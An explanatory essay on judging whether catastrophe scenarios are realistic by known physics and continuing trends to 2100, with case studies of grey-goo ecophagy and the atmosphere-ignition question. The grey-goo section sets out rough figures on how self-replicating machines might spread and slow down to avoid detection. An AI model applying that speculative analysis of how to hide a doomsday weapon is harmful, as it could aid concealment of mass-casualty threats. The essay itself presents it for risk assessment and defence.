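# When is a catastrophe scenario realistic? The test of continuing technological trends and known physics

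## What the criterion says and where it comes from

Researchers who study threats to humanity work largely with scenarios, which describe how events could lead to an outcome and are meant for analysis, not prediction. The subjects range from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to technologies that nobody has built. Most of these events have never happened, so researchers cannot use past cases to choose which ones to study, and the list grows easily. In *A map typology of human extinction risks*, Alexei Turchin recalls that his own list soon reached around 100 items, not all of them really dangerous.

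One way to shorten a list of catastrophe scenarios is to keep only the realistic ones. Under this criterion, a scenario is realistic if it violates no known physics and needs no technology beyond what current trends would deliver by 2100 if they continued. A weapon that draws unlimited energy from nothing is ruled out because it violates known physics. A project to tow the Earth into a colder orbit breaks no physical law, but it is ruled out because no current trend points to engines of that size by 2100.

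The end date of 2100 is a common convention. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) gathered 25 experts on the gravest dangers of the twenty-first century, and *Structure of the global catastrophe* (Turchin, 2008) set the same limit in its subtitle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured that continued research will eventually obtain every important capability that physics permits. If he is right, a trend condition without a date would exclude almost nothing. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom also asks people who doubt some future technology whether they doubt that it can ever exist or only that it will come soon. Under the criterion, the second doubt is enough to exclude a scenario. Because the end date is fixed, the time left for trends to run shrinks, from 91 years in 2009 to 74 in 2026. The criterion also admits a technology due in 2095 and excludes one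 due in 2105, although no forecaster can tell the two apart.

### The basic terms

A global catastrophe is an event that seriously harms human well-being worldwide, though the review *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risks have no single precise definition. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This category goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). The two differ in whether humanity can recover. Bostrom gives an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States as an example of a global catastrophe that would probably not end in extinction. His other example is a disease that kills everyone it infects. If some groups isolated themselves in time, the species could survive even if 95% or more of its members died. A scenario's severity doesn't affect whether it is realistic, so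 the criterion applies to both kinds.

A scenario also represents a wider class of similar events. The Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), a talk by Max Daniel on risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, opens with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man torments a digital copy of a woman until she obeys. Daniel calls it virtually certain that this will never happen, because no future that people imagine now is likely to happen exactly as imagined. He is interested in the many futures that resemble it in the ways that matter. The criterion is likewise best applied to a kind of event and the technology that any version of it would need.

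Four more terms describe how seriously to take a scenario, and a strange scenario from Turchin's essay helps to distinguish them. "Stevenson's probe" is a hypothetical drop of at least 60,000 tons of molten iron that would melt through the mantle and carry instruments to the Earth's core. Milan Cirkovic argued that it would leave a channel of molten debris through which the core could release enough gas to kill all life. This example assumes that he is right.

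The iron drop scenario is then physically possible, meaning consistent with the laws of physics, whether or not anyone could bring it about. A scenario is technologically feasible if it can be achieved with tools, materials and knowledge available by a stated date. The iron drop is not feasible, since Turchin considers it possible in theory but impossible in practice. But a geologist told him of a cheaper design, a nuclear reactor that would melt its way down at 1,000 km a month. If the reactor would work, the scenario becomes feasible, but it still may not be plausible, meaning worth taking seriously on stated grounds (each field that uses the word sets its own). The geologist's institute had no money to build the reactor, though Turchin argues that such a probe could serve as a cheap doomsday weapon for blackmail. Probability is the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the evidence supports.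 Someone who accepts Turchin's argument may call the scenario plausible and still give it a tiny probability, because the evidence is one conversation about a secret design.

### The weak and the strong reading

"Needs only the continuation of current trends" has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the event could occur if technology keeps developing as it has, without any further invention. On the strong reading, continued trends would themselves bring the event about.

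Bostrom's nuclear war scenario passes the criterion on the weak reading, because the weapons exist, but fails on the strong one. Someone has to order a launch, and technological trends extended to 2100 don't determine whether anyone will.

Global warming is different because the continuing trend itself causes the damage. In 2009, Bostrom used estimates from the United Nations' climate panel that assumed no mitigation. The panel estimated average warming by the end of the century at 1.8°C in the lowest of six scenarios (with a range from 1.1 to 2.9°C) and 4.0°C in the highest (2.4 to 6.4°C). Warming of that order meets the condition on both readings, but it would not necessarily be a global catastrophe. Bostrom thought that economic growth would far exceed the losses, even if unchecked warming cost the equivalent of 5 to 20% of consumption per head, as the Stern Review estimated.

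The strong reading is also much easier to get wrong, as the history of nuclear proliferation shows. In 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised President Kennedy that falling production costs made it realistic to expect at least eight new nuclear powers within ten years. Kennedy thought there might be 25 nuclear states by the end of the 1970s. Beard and Bronson (2023) report in *A Brief History of Existential Risk and the People Who Worked to Mitigate It* that, by some estimates, as many as 56 states have at some time been able to start a weapons programme, but only ten ever developed weapons, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. The capability spread, but most governments that had it chose not to use it. On the weak reading, a world of 25 nuclear powers was a realistic scenario in 1963, and nothing that happened later makes that judgement wrong, but on the strong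 reading it was a forecast that failed.

Natural disasters give another reason to prefer the weak reading. An asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption needs no technology, so it trivially meets the trend condition on that reading. On the strong reading, both would be unrealistic because no technological trend would bring them about, which is odd given that both have happened many times in Earth's history. The strong reading does identify a group worth knowing about, the disasters that would happen by default if everyone carried on as before, but these are only some of the realistic ones.

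The weak reading should require the trends to hold only until the disaster strikes. A nuclear war or any collapse of civilisation would break most of the trends that the criterion relies on. Taken literally, a requirement that they continue to 2100 would therefore rule out all such events. Baumann (2017), in an introduction to risks of astronomical suffering, makes a similar exception when he expects technological progress to continue "barring extinction or civilizational collapse".

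### Necessary, sufficient or both

Under the criterion, a scenario is realistic *if* it meets the two conditions. Taken literally, this makes the conditions sufficient but leaves open whether a scenario that fails them is realistic. Anyone who uses the criterion to reject unrealistic scenarios is also treating the conditions as necessary. Using the criterion to accept scenarios has different weaknesses from using it to reject them.

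The criterion is too permissive as a sufficient condition because it doesn't account for human conduct. Every nuclear-armed government could bomb its own capital on the same morning without new technology or any violation of physical law, but the scenario is unrealistic because the governments have no motive. Baumann's argument that large-scale suffering is a serious prospect assumes that technological progress will not soon halt, that advanced technology will make it easier to cause suffering, and that people in power may not care enough about weaker beings. The criterion has no counterpart to the third assumption. Baumann concedes in a note that the second proves nothing without a motive, and refers to the "giant cheesecake fallacy", the mistake of inferring that someone will bake an enormous cheesecake because they can.

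A scenario needs to explain why people would act as it describes, but the explanation need not involve malice. Factory farming is Baumann's main example of a great harm that grew out of economic incentives and indifference, and Daniel adds that most wars do not come from evil intent either.

Used as a necessary condition, the criterion risks the opposite error of rejecting a scenario that later happens. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in *The World Set Free* in 1914, when extrapolating from weapons trends would have given his idea little support. By 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard were warning President Roosevelt about such a bomb, and in 1945 atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom points out that many of the existential risks that now look most significant were first conceived in recent decades, and he expects that more remain to be discovered. Some of those will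 presumably involve technologies that present trends give no reason to expect.

The criterion is still useful as a filter if rejection is provisional. A scenario that fails is inconsistent with current trends or known physics, and should be reconsidered when either changes. A scenario that passes deserves closer analysis, starting with motive. The criterion is therefore most defensible on the weak reading, where passing is necessary for a scenario to count as realistic, subject to revision, but sufficient only to justify analysing it.

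### How extinction became a matter of natural law

Each half of the criterion depends on an idea that people did not always have. To judge the future by technological trends, people must first notice that technology changes. Bostrom observes that for most of history it changed too slowly for anyone to see. Detecting the change would have meant comparing distant periods using records that did not exist. He follows the economist Robert Heilbroner, who held that until about the start of the eighteenth century, people nearly everywhere expected the material conditions of life to stay the same. Hope in science came later, and today's mixture of hope and dread dates mostly from after the Second World War.

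The physics condition separates modern extinction scenarios from religious stories about the end of the world. Those stories are among the oldest that survive, and the Mesopotamian flood myth may be the oldest of all. In them, humanity always continues in some form, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or through an endless cycle of rebirth. Beard and Bronson call modern scenarios "naturalistic", because we understand how the events could happen within the laws of nature, and "absolute", because there may be no reprieve and no afterlife.

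Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, give four reasons why this way of thinking came so late. Scientists largely denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Most people thought humans were fundamentally separate from the rest of nature until Darwin showed otherwise. Until the nineteenth century, the only accounts of humanity's fate were religious. And until the second half of the twentieth, the only mechanism scientists agreed could kill everyone was the second law of thermodynamics, under which the universe slowly runs out of usable energy.

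Novelists and poets imagined human extinction without waiting for scientists to supply a mechanism. In 1805 Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville imagined a human race dwindling through infertility. Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) describes a lifeless Earth and was probably influenced by the eruption of Mount Tambora the year before. Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) kills off humanity, mostly by plague, in the last decades of the twenty-first century. After physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics in the early 1850s, writers began to imagine the world ending in cold. The traveller in Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895) goes 30 million years ahead and finds a dark and nearly dead world.

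These works are naturalistic, but that isn't enough to make them realistic under the criterion. A worldwide plague can meet it. Wells's freezing Earth fails, whatever its physics, because it comes 30 million years too late. A character in Jules Verne's *Five Weeks in a Balloon* fears that some immense boiler, heated to three thousand atmospheres, will blow up the planet. This scenario is naturalistic because it involves no god, but no boiler holds anything near the energy required. The physics condition requires that the cause could produce the effect, in addition to being naturalistic.

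After 1945 scientists took over the subject, starting with nuclear weapons. In 1955 a manifesto by Bertrand Russell, Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. Isaac Asimov, a biochemist as well as a novelist, wrote the first book-length non-fiction survey of such disasters in 1979. But fiction still influenced how people judged scenarios. Beard and Torres point out that storytellers choose disasters that readers will enjoy, so people come to think boring scenarios too far-fetched to take seriously. They cite Bostrom's name for this error, "good-story bias".

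### Realistic and symbolic futures

In *The Future of Humanity*, which he circulated as a draft in 2007, Bostrom distinguishes stories about the future from serious speculation. He writes that people have long used the future to project their hopes and fears, to tell morality tales, to write satire and to rally political movements. He does not object to these uses, but decisions about climate, nuclear waste or research funding rest on assumptions about what will actually happen. He therefore confines himself to "realistic" thought about the future, by which he means speculation meant to be judged on its literal plausibility.

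In the criterion, "realistic" describes the content of a claim. Bostrom uses the word to describe the spirit in which someone puts a claim forward, so an earnest forecast that breaks the law of conservation of energy would still qualify. His distinction comes first, because the physics of a scenario is only worth checking if the scenario is meant literally.

Bostrom also responds to Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who called predictability "irrelevant" when writing about the social effects of nanotechnology. They argued that preparing for the future requires knowledge, a capacity to learn from experience, attention to the present and resilient institutions, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom replies that each of these depends on prediction. Learning from experience helps only if past lessons will apply later, attention to the present helps only if the present reveals something stable,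 and choosing a resilient institution means foreseeing what it will have to withstand.

The reply is sound, but it calls only for modest predictions, which Crow and Sarewitz could accept while still refusing to forecast the year 2100. Bostrom adds a point that is more useful for the criterion, which is that predictability comes in degrees. Ruling out even one scenario requires some predictability, so a test that excludes scenarios without forecasting anything still gives information about the future. Predictability also need not decrease the further ahead we look. A traveller's position an hour into her journey may be hard to predict, even if she is nearly certain to have arrived after five hours.

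Several authors come close to the criterion. Turchin holds that any map of extinction risks must be based on a model of the future. He bases his own on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's model, in which technology grows exponentially and yields "super technologies" around the middle of this century. This is a trend condition that assumes one very steep trend. Baumann also relies on continued progress but gives no date, expecting space colonisation to become feasible only "at some point". Daniel says that worries about cosmic suffering rest on "our best scientific theories" and on empirical knowledge of the world, and require no technology beyond what researchers on AI risk already consider. His argument is therefore only as strong as those researchers' expectations about technology.

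The criterion summarises a standard that authors in this field use but do not state. Because there is no agreed statement of it, the field has yet to settle how to compare risks that differ in their evidence and plausibility, a problem that *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the study of human extinction, points out.

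## Consistency with known physics

A scenario fails the physics condition if any step in it contradicts an established law. Thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion, because no machine can put out more energy than it takes in, and every real machine loses some as waste heat. Relativity rules out signals faster than light, so a disaster that starts in another galaxy cannot strike the Earth at the same moment. The condition also excludes effects without a physical cause, such as a curse that kills at a distance.

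Few serious scenarios break a physical law so openly, and testing them mostly means checking quantities, such as the energy in Verne's exploding boiler. The test applies to a scenario's mechanism, whatever the effect. A wish alone cannot move a cup, but it could move a steel one through a device that reads brain signals and switches on a magnet.

The physicist Michio Kaku sorts the technologies of science fiction into three classes by how far they conflict with physics. According to a review in The Independent, *Physics of the Impossible, By Michio Kaku*, Class I technologies are impossible today but violate no known law, and might exist in some reduced form within a couple of hundred years. Examples include teleportation and psychokinesis, and Skeptic magazine also lists force fields, invisibility and starships. Class II technologies, such as time machines, are at the edge of present understanding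 and might take millennia or millions of years to develop. Class III contains only perpetual motion machines and precognition, which violate the known laws of physics.

Only Class III fails the physics condition outright. Class II fails the trend condition whatever physicists eventually conclude, because its dates are far beyond 2100. Class I passes the physics condition, but its timescale of a couple of hundred years could mean before or after 2100, so each case depends on the trend condition.

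Whether faster-than-light travel is consistent with known physics depends on the exact claim. Kaku puts it in Class II. The physicist David Deutsch, in a passage that the newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* reproduces, gives faster-than-light communication as an example of what the laws of nature forbid. These positions conflict less than they seem to. Nothing can overtake a beam of light along the same path, but Kaku's Class II also includes wormholes, as the Los Angeles Times (2008) noted in its review. A wormhole would be a short cut through space, and physicists don't know whether a usable one can exist.

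Any exclusion based on known physics is provisional. The Los Angeles Times quotes Kaku as writing that physicists would have to rethink their subject at a basic level if either Class III technology ever worked. The blog CleanTechies goes further than Kaku and describes Class III as violating all possible future laws as well as current ones. New knowledge can also rule out a scenario that once seemed possible. Bostrom counts the possibility that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere as a real risk at the time, although we now know it was physically impossible.

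### Three strengths of the condition

People who say that physics allows a scenario may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that no known law forbids it. A stronger claim is that established theory describes the mechanism. The strongest is that a design or calculation with actual quantities shows that the mechanism would work.

The atomic bomb went through all three in about thirty years. When Wells imagined it in 1914, physicists knew that radioactive atoms release energy. No law forbade releasing it quickly, but no theory described how to do it. By 1939, when Einstein and Szilard wrote to Roosevelt, physicists had discovered nuclear fission and could describe a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus sets off others. During the war they calculated how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed and how to bring it together fast enough.

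Taken literally, the criterion requires only the weakest version, that no known physics prohibits the scenario. This version is the right one for rejecting scenarios, but passing it is a poor reason to accept one, because nobody may understand the subject well enough to find the prohibition. The strongest version can reject realistic scenarios. In 1939 it would have excluded the atomic bomb, which was dropped on Hiroshima six years later.

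The version of the test that requires a known mechanism is the most useful for deciding what to analyse, because an analyst who knows the mechanism knows what to calculate to find how large or how fast the disaster could be. Asteroid impacts meet even the strongest version, since the energy of an impact follows from the asteroid's mass and speed. Scenarios that involve unbuilt machines are harder to assess because nobody can measure the machines.

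### Theoretical applied science

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a way to do such calculations before anyone can build the machine. He calls it theoretical applied science, or exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in the blog post *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". The work resembles the early, conceptual stage of ordinary engineering, but it leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce rather than to a product, as LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains.

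The designer chooses a system whose parts behave in ways established theory covers, then derives its properties from that theory or simulates them on a computer. The design can assume manufacturing tools that don't exist yet, as long as the finished object obeys known physics. The result is a lower bound on future capability, because if a rough design works on paper, later engineers with better tools should be able to do at least as well.

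Drexler's standard example is the rocket, which he discusses in a passage reproduced in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). In the early twentieth century nobody had the engineering expertise or metalworking techniques to build large aerospace vehicles. But physicists understood rocket propulsion well, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure fairly accurately. People who studied the question were therefore confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

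In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler applies the method to factories that would build objects molecule by molecule. He begins with physical principles, including how heat shakes small parts out of position, how radiation damages them and how much energy they waste. From these he derives the performance of bearings, gears, motors and mechanical computers, and then whole manufacturing systems. Only the last part of the book discusses how people might develop such factories, and it works backwards from the finished system to tools closer to those of 1992.

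Such a study can show that a machine would work if it existed, and roughly how well. It can't show what the machine would cost, which series of inventions would lead to it or when it would arrive. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation in 1903, but nobody could have used it to predict that the first satellite would reach orbit in 1957. The essay *Theoretical Applied Science* defends nanotechnology on these grounds. It says that people who complain that the field's advocates only talk are judging it as a traditional engineering project, when nobody expects products even in the next decade. It blames the few who do hope for early results for distracting from the real value of Drexler's work.

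The method is also only as reliable as the theory behind it. A writer for Nanotechnology Now points out that scientists can't make dependable claims about the complicated real world until engineers have tried their theories in practice, and presents Drexler's method as a way to connect theory and practice. Bostrom thinks it is arguably the best method available for judging imaginary technologies, but accepts that it will not always give a definite yes or no.

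The answer is still disputed for *Nanosystems*. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on the sceptical blog Soft Machines, calls it a carefully written book whose proposals "do not obviously break physical laws". The post still finds difficulties in the proposals, and argues that any comparison of approaches must also consider how easy each would be to carry out. A critic can therefore accept that the proposals meet the weakest version of the physics condition and still doubt that the machines would work as designed.

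### From possible to achievable

Deutsch holds that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable given the right knowledge". He argues for this in *Constructor Theory* (2012), which proposes to restate physics in terms of which transformations, or "tasks", are possible. Under the current definition, given in *Constructor theory of time* (2025), a task is possible if there is no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably some device could perform it.

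The argument starts from a possible task that nobody ever performs well. That may be an accident, which would prove nothing. If there is an obstacle, it may be a lack of knowledge or wealth, which Deutsch calls "parochial" and says doesn't make a task impossible. Otherwise, the obstacle would remain no matter what anyone learned. A true statement that it would always remain would then be a law of nature, and that law would have forbidden the task all along.

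One objection is that the claim is a tautology, since it seems to mean only that we can solve a problem if we know how to solve it. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* answers that Deutsch is claiming that only the laws of physics limit what we can come to know. The claim then has some content, but the argument doesn't establish it, because dividing obstacles into laws and shortages doesn't show that anyone can overcome the shortages.

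Bostrom raises the possibility that some technology might be consistent with physical law and the available materials, yet so hard to develop that even an indefinitely long effort would not produce it. If Deutsch called this difficulty parochial, "achievable" would cover things that nobody will ever achieve. If he called it a law of nature, the laws would include facts about the difficulty of research that no physics textbook contains.

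Even if Deutsch is right, his claim doesn't establish when anything will happen. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) states that a possible task may never be performed, because nobody may ever build the device for it and supply the right materials. Deutsch sets aside shortages of knowledge and wealth as parochial, but they are the main reason most physically possible disasters can't happen this year. The trend condition addresses whether those shortages will end by 2100.

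Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular devices. If nobody funds one route to a capability, researchers may reach that capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort.

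Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult ever to develop. Or a capability might depend on one particular technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues elsewhere. A society might ban it permanently, for example, or never think of it. Someone can also accept the conjecture but expect its condition to fail because something, such as a global catastrophe, stops research before the work is complete.

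The conjecture cannot replace the trend condition because "will obtain" has no deadline. A capability could arrive in 2030 or in the year 9000 and satisfy it equally well. Bostrom says that research priorities can change how soon a capability arrives, but the conjecture is about where development ends, regardless of its short-term direction.

### Machines that consume the biosphere

The best-known scenario of this kind comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which Drexler warned that tough, self-replicating machines could outcompete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. The idea became known as "grey goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated how fast this could happen. "Ecophagy" is his word for the consumption of an ecosystem.

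Physics rules out the version in which the machines consume the planet itself. Proposed machines of this size need between 10⁵ and 10⁹ watts per cubic metre, while the natural radioactivity of ordinary rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre. Living matter is much more useful to them because it provides carbon for building and chemical energy. Freitas therefore concentrates on the biosphere, whose mass he estimates at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, about 23% of it carbon.

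Replication alone sets hardly any limit on the speed. Freitas's smallest plausible machine has about 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and needs at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes. A population that starts with mass M₀ and grows unhindered has a mass after time t of

M = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where τ is the replication time. The carbon in the biosphere could support about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. A single machine would reach that total after 76 replication times, or just over two hours.

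The machines would also need time to spread. If the wind carried them at 10 metres a second from one release site, they would take more than three weeks to reach the far side of the Earth, but spreading from a million evenly spaced sites would take only about 40 minutes. Replication might also take up to 41 times longer, because the designs of the time used far more sulphur than living things or rocks contain. Even then, two hours would become less than four days.

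Waste heat is a much tighter limit. Every machine gives off heat as it builds a copy, and if too many work at once they cook the organic matter that they feed on. Freitas considers the last replication cycle, when the machines have already converted half the biosphere and double once more. If that cycle releases energy E over a time t_last, the Earth has to radiate this heat as well as the heat that it receives from the sun. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the two sides balance when

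E / t_last + P_sun = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here R is the Earth's radius, σ is a physical constant, T is the surface temperature in kelvins and P_sun is the absorbed sunlight, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates, and Freitas sets it at 0.97, the value for soot. Solving for the time gives

t_last ≈ E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷) seconds

In this model, the surface temperature without any machines is 281 K, or 8°C. The table gives the shortest possible final cycle at several higher temperatures, with one column for machines whose construction releases 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat per kilogram and another for 0.1 MJ.

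| Mean surface temperature | Final cycle at 100 MJ/kg | Final cycle at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 320 K (47°C) | 46 days | 1 hour |
| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 500 K (227°C) | 3.5 days | 5 minutes |

Freitas's main result, in the top row, is that machines would need about 20 months if they kept global warming to about 4°C, which he took as roughly the threshold for immediate detection by climatologists. Faster machines would be hotter and easier to notice. Water boils above 100°C at normal pressure, and wood and paper can catch fire by about 500 K (about 230°C), so the fastest machines would destroy the material they consume.

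The thousandfold gap between the columns comes from engineering assumptions, since physical law allows both figures. Drexler estimated 100 MJ/kg for methods that make no special effort to save energy, and argued that nearly reversible chemistry could in theory reduce this to 0.1 MJ/kg. Freitas replies that no known design could do this and that early molecular machines are unlikely to be much more efficient than natural enzymes. For comparison, photosynthesis uses about 38 MJ to fix a kilogram of carbon. Freitas's argument is reasonable for early machines, but it does not rule out more efficient ones later.

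Even the 20 months look too long on Freitas's own numbers. That time corresponds to about 5 × 10²³ joules of heat, or 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter. But Drexler's estimate is per kilogram of finished product, and the finished machines would weigh less than a quarter as much as the biosphere. The whole conversion would therefore release about 1.2 × 10²³ joules, close to the 10²³ joules that Freitas says would come from burning all life on Earth. At 4°C of warming, the Earth would radiate that much extra heat in four to five months. Heat would still limit how fast the conversion could happen, but the defenders would have much less time than 20 months.

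Some of Freitas's other simplifications understate how conspicuous the machines would be. The model ignores greenhouse gases, which would amplify the warming, and a realistic emissivity of 0.69 would lengthen the final cycle by about 40%. The oceans could absorb 10²³ joules and warm by only about 0.01°C, but Freitas argues that the heat would have little chance to reach deep water because it would appear where the machines were feeding, under a thin layer of still air that insulates well.

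Machines designed to avoid notice would multiply at full speed until they reached a chosen temperature limit, then slow down. With a replication time of 100 seconds and a limit of 300 K, they would have to slow down after converting only 0.001% of the biosphere. The remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months. They could hide from heat sensors by multiplying even more slowly, but direct sampling could find them, and plants would have time to grow back. Freitas estimates that regrowth could offset a loss of between 0.4% and 10% of the biosphere each year.

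The trade-off between speed and concealment is weaker in another of Freitas's scenarios, in which solar-powered machines float in the air and make copies of themselves from its gases. They would kill by blocking sunlight, so they would not need to consume the biosphere. He calculates that the smallest efficient design could dim the sun by 1%, enough for instruments to detect, after 1.85 days and black out the sky after 2.0 days, leaving about three and a half hours to respond. Freitas proposes more sensitive dust monitors, and nets carried by 88 million kilograms of defensive machines, which people would have to build and position in advance.

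These figures are limits on a machine that nobody has designed. The scenario passes the weaker versions of the physics condition, because no known law forbids such a machine and established theory describes how it would grow and heat its surroundings. It fails the strongest version because Freitas did not show how to build something that could digest every kind of living matter. He expected building one to take a long, deliberate effort, and thought it highly unlikely to happen by accident.

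### Later views of the danger

Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined seemed to allow early detection if someone was watching for it. He recommended constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by satellite, a long-term research programme on defences, and an immediate moratorium on building autonomous foraging replicators in hardware, though he would still allow simulations.

Other writers doubted that detection would be enough. In 2002 Bostrom argued that a destructive replicator seemed considerably easier to develop than an effective global defence against one, so there would probably be a period of vulnerability. He ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the sudden causes of extinction on his list, and accidental misuse well below it, because engineers could make replicators depend on a rare chemical or avoid self-replication entirely. *Re: Freitas on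 Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply from May 2000, predicted that nanotechnology would produce advanced fighter jets and large numbers of nuclear weapons before anything able to attack the biosphere. It argued that the world would have to survive those weapons first, even if Freitas was right in every detail.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* later restated Freitas's conclusion more cautiously, saying that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The book also opposes blocking the research, arguing that a ban would fail and would mostly slow the responsible groups working on defence. It notes that Bill Joy, a prominent critic of nanotechnology, objected to the idea of a defensive shield in 2000.

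By 2004 Drexler thought that his original warning had done harm. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". He still held that physical law doesn't forbid runaway replication, but his view of the engineering had changed. He and Chris Phoenix had concluded that systems that don't copy themselves would manufacture things more simply and efficiently. Drexler now pictured a desktop factory no more mobile than a printer, and saw no incentive for anyone to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. He thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology under economic and strategic competition.

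Drexler's argument is more convincing against the fear of an accident than against the fear of an attack. A manufacturer has no reason to build a less efficient machine, but someone who wants to destroy the biosphere isn't trying to manufacture efficiently. His case against the scenario therefore depends on motive, which the physics condition doesn't cover.

In a 2013 article on atomically precise manufacturing, his later name for the technology, Drexler didn't mention replicators. He wrote that physics and engineering show that the path of development is open, and that researchers had gone from structures of a dozen atoms to structures of a million in about a century. He thought the greatest obstacles were now institutional. He warned that the path would not be short, and didn't say when it would end.

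## Scenarios that turn on unknown physics

Whether a scenario fits known physics depends on when it is judged, because later discoveries can reverse the verdict. Lord Kelvin, for example, used the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat to estimate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He could not allow for the heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) classifies this as a failure of theory, since the gap was in the physics of the day and not in how Kelvin applied it. An atomic bomb would also have been judged impossible under that physics, because it would have seemed to create energy from nothing.

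### A reassurance from 1940

In 1940 *Scientific American* published a one-page article by J. Harrington called "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". Physicists had recently split uranium atoms, and some people feared that the samples at Columbia University might blow up New York. Harrington reassured them by citing a French experiment. Each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others, but the neutrons moved too fast to interact with many atoms, so the reaction died out. The French team warned that this result might hold only for their arrangement, a large mass of uranium under water. Harrington added that most scientists thought it very likely held in general.

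Anders Sandberg, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, examines the mistake in a blog post that borrows the article's title, *Don't Worry*. He doesn't dispute the French result, but he faults the assumption that nobody would change the conditions, writing that "The natural state is not a reliable indicator of the technical state." Engineers can slow the neutrons with a moderator, which makes a reactor possible, or choose an isotope that fast neutrons can split, which makes a bomb possible.

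Sandberg looks for three things in an argument of this kind: conditions that nobody can change, a result that extends smoothly beyond them, and an impossibility that is relevant to the danger. The 1940 argument lacked the first two. He illustrates the third with AI. Even if AI systems will always hallucinate, it doesn't follow that they are safe, because people hallucinate too and can still be dangerous.

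Sandberg relates the 1940 article to two errors that the writer Arthur C. Clarke described in *Profiles of the Future*. A "failure of nerve" is refusing to follow an extrapolation to its consequences, which often leads to overconfident claims that something is impossible. A "failure of imagination" is not looking outside the known domain, or not admitting that anything could be there.

Harrington's article looks more like a failure of nerve. Physicists already knew about fission and neutrons, and Einstein and Szilard had written to Roosevelt the year before. The physics condition gives some protection against this error if the analyst asks which law forbids the scenario and does not accept one failed experiment as an answer. It does not protect against a failure of imagination, because nobody can check a scenario against an undiscovered law.

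### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, put the probability very low. But he could not rule it out, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The scenario violated no known law, established theory described its mechanism, and only a reliable reaction rate was missing from the calculation.

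The first test of an atomic bomb went ahead in July 1945. A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the theoretical case in a classified report. They reasoned that the reaction could spread only if fusion supplied energy to the heated air faster than the air lost it. On the supply side, the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), which the fragments share with nearby nuclei through collisions. On the loss side, the hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which radiate it away as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes. The three physicists summarised the balance in a "safety factor":

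safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

A safety factor below 1 would mean that the reaction could spread. They had no measurements of the reaction rate, so they estimated it from the size of the nucleus, and in one version they assumed that it did not fall at lower energies. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The lowest safety factor was about 1.6, just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, according to the abstract reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

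The margin of 1.6 applies to air at more than 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nuclear explosions heat the atmosphere to only a few million degrees, where fusion is far less likely. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing reaction rates. The results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so the real margin was wider than the calculated one.

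The report still ended by acknowledging a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, as Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. It called for further work because its argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

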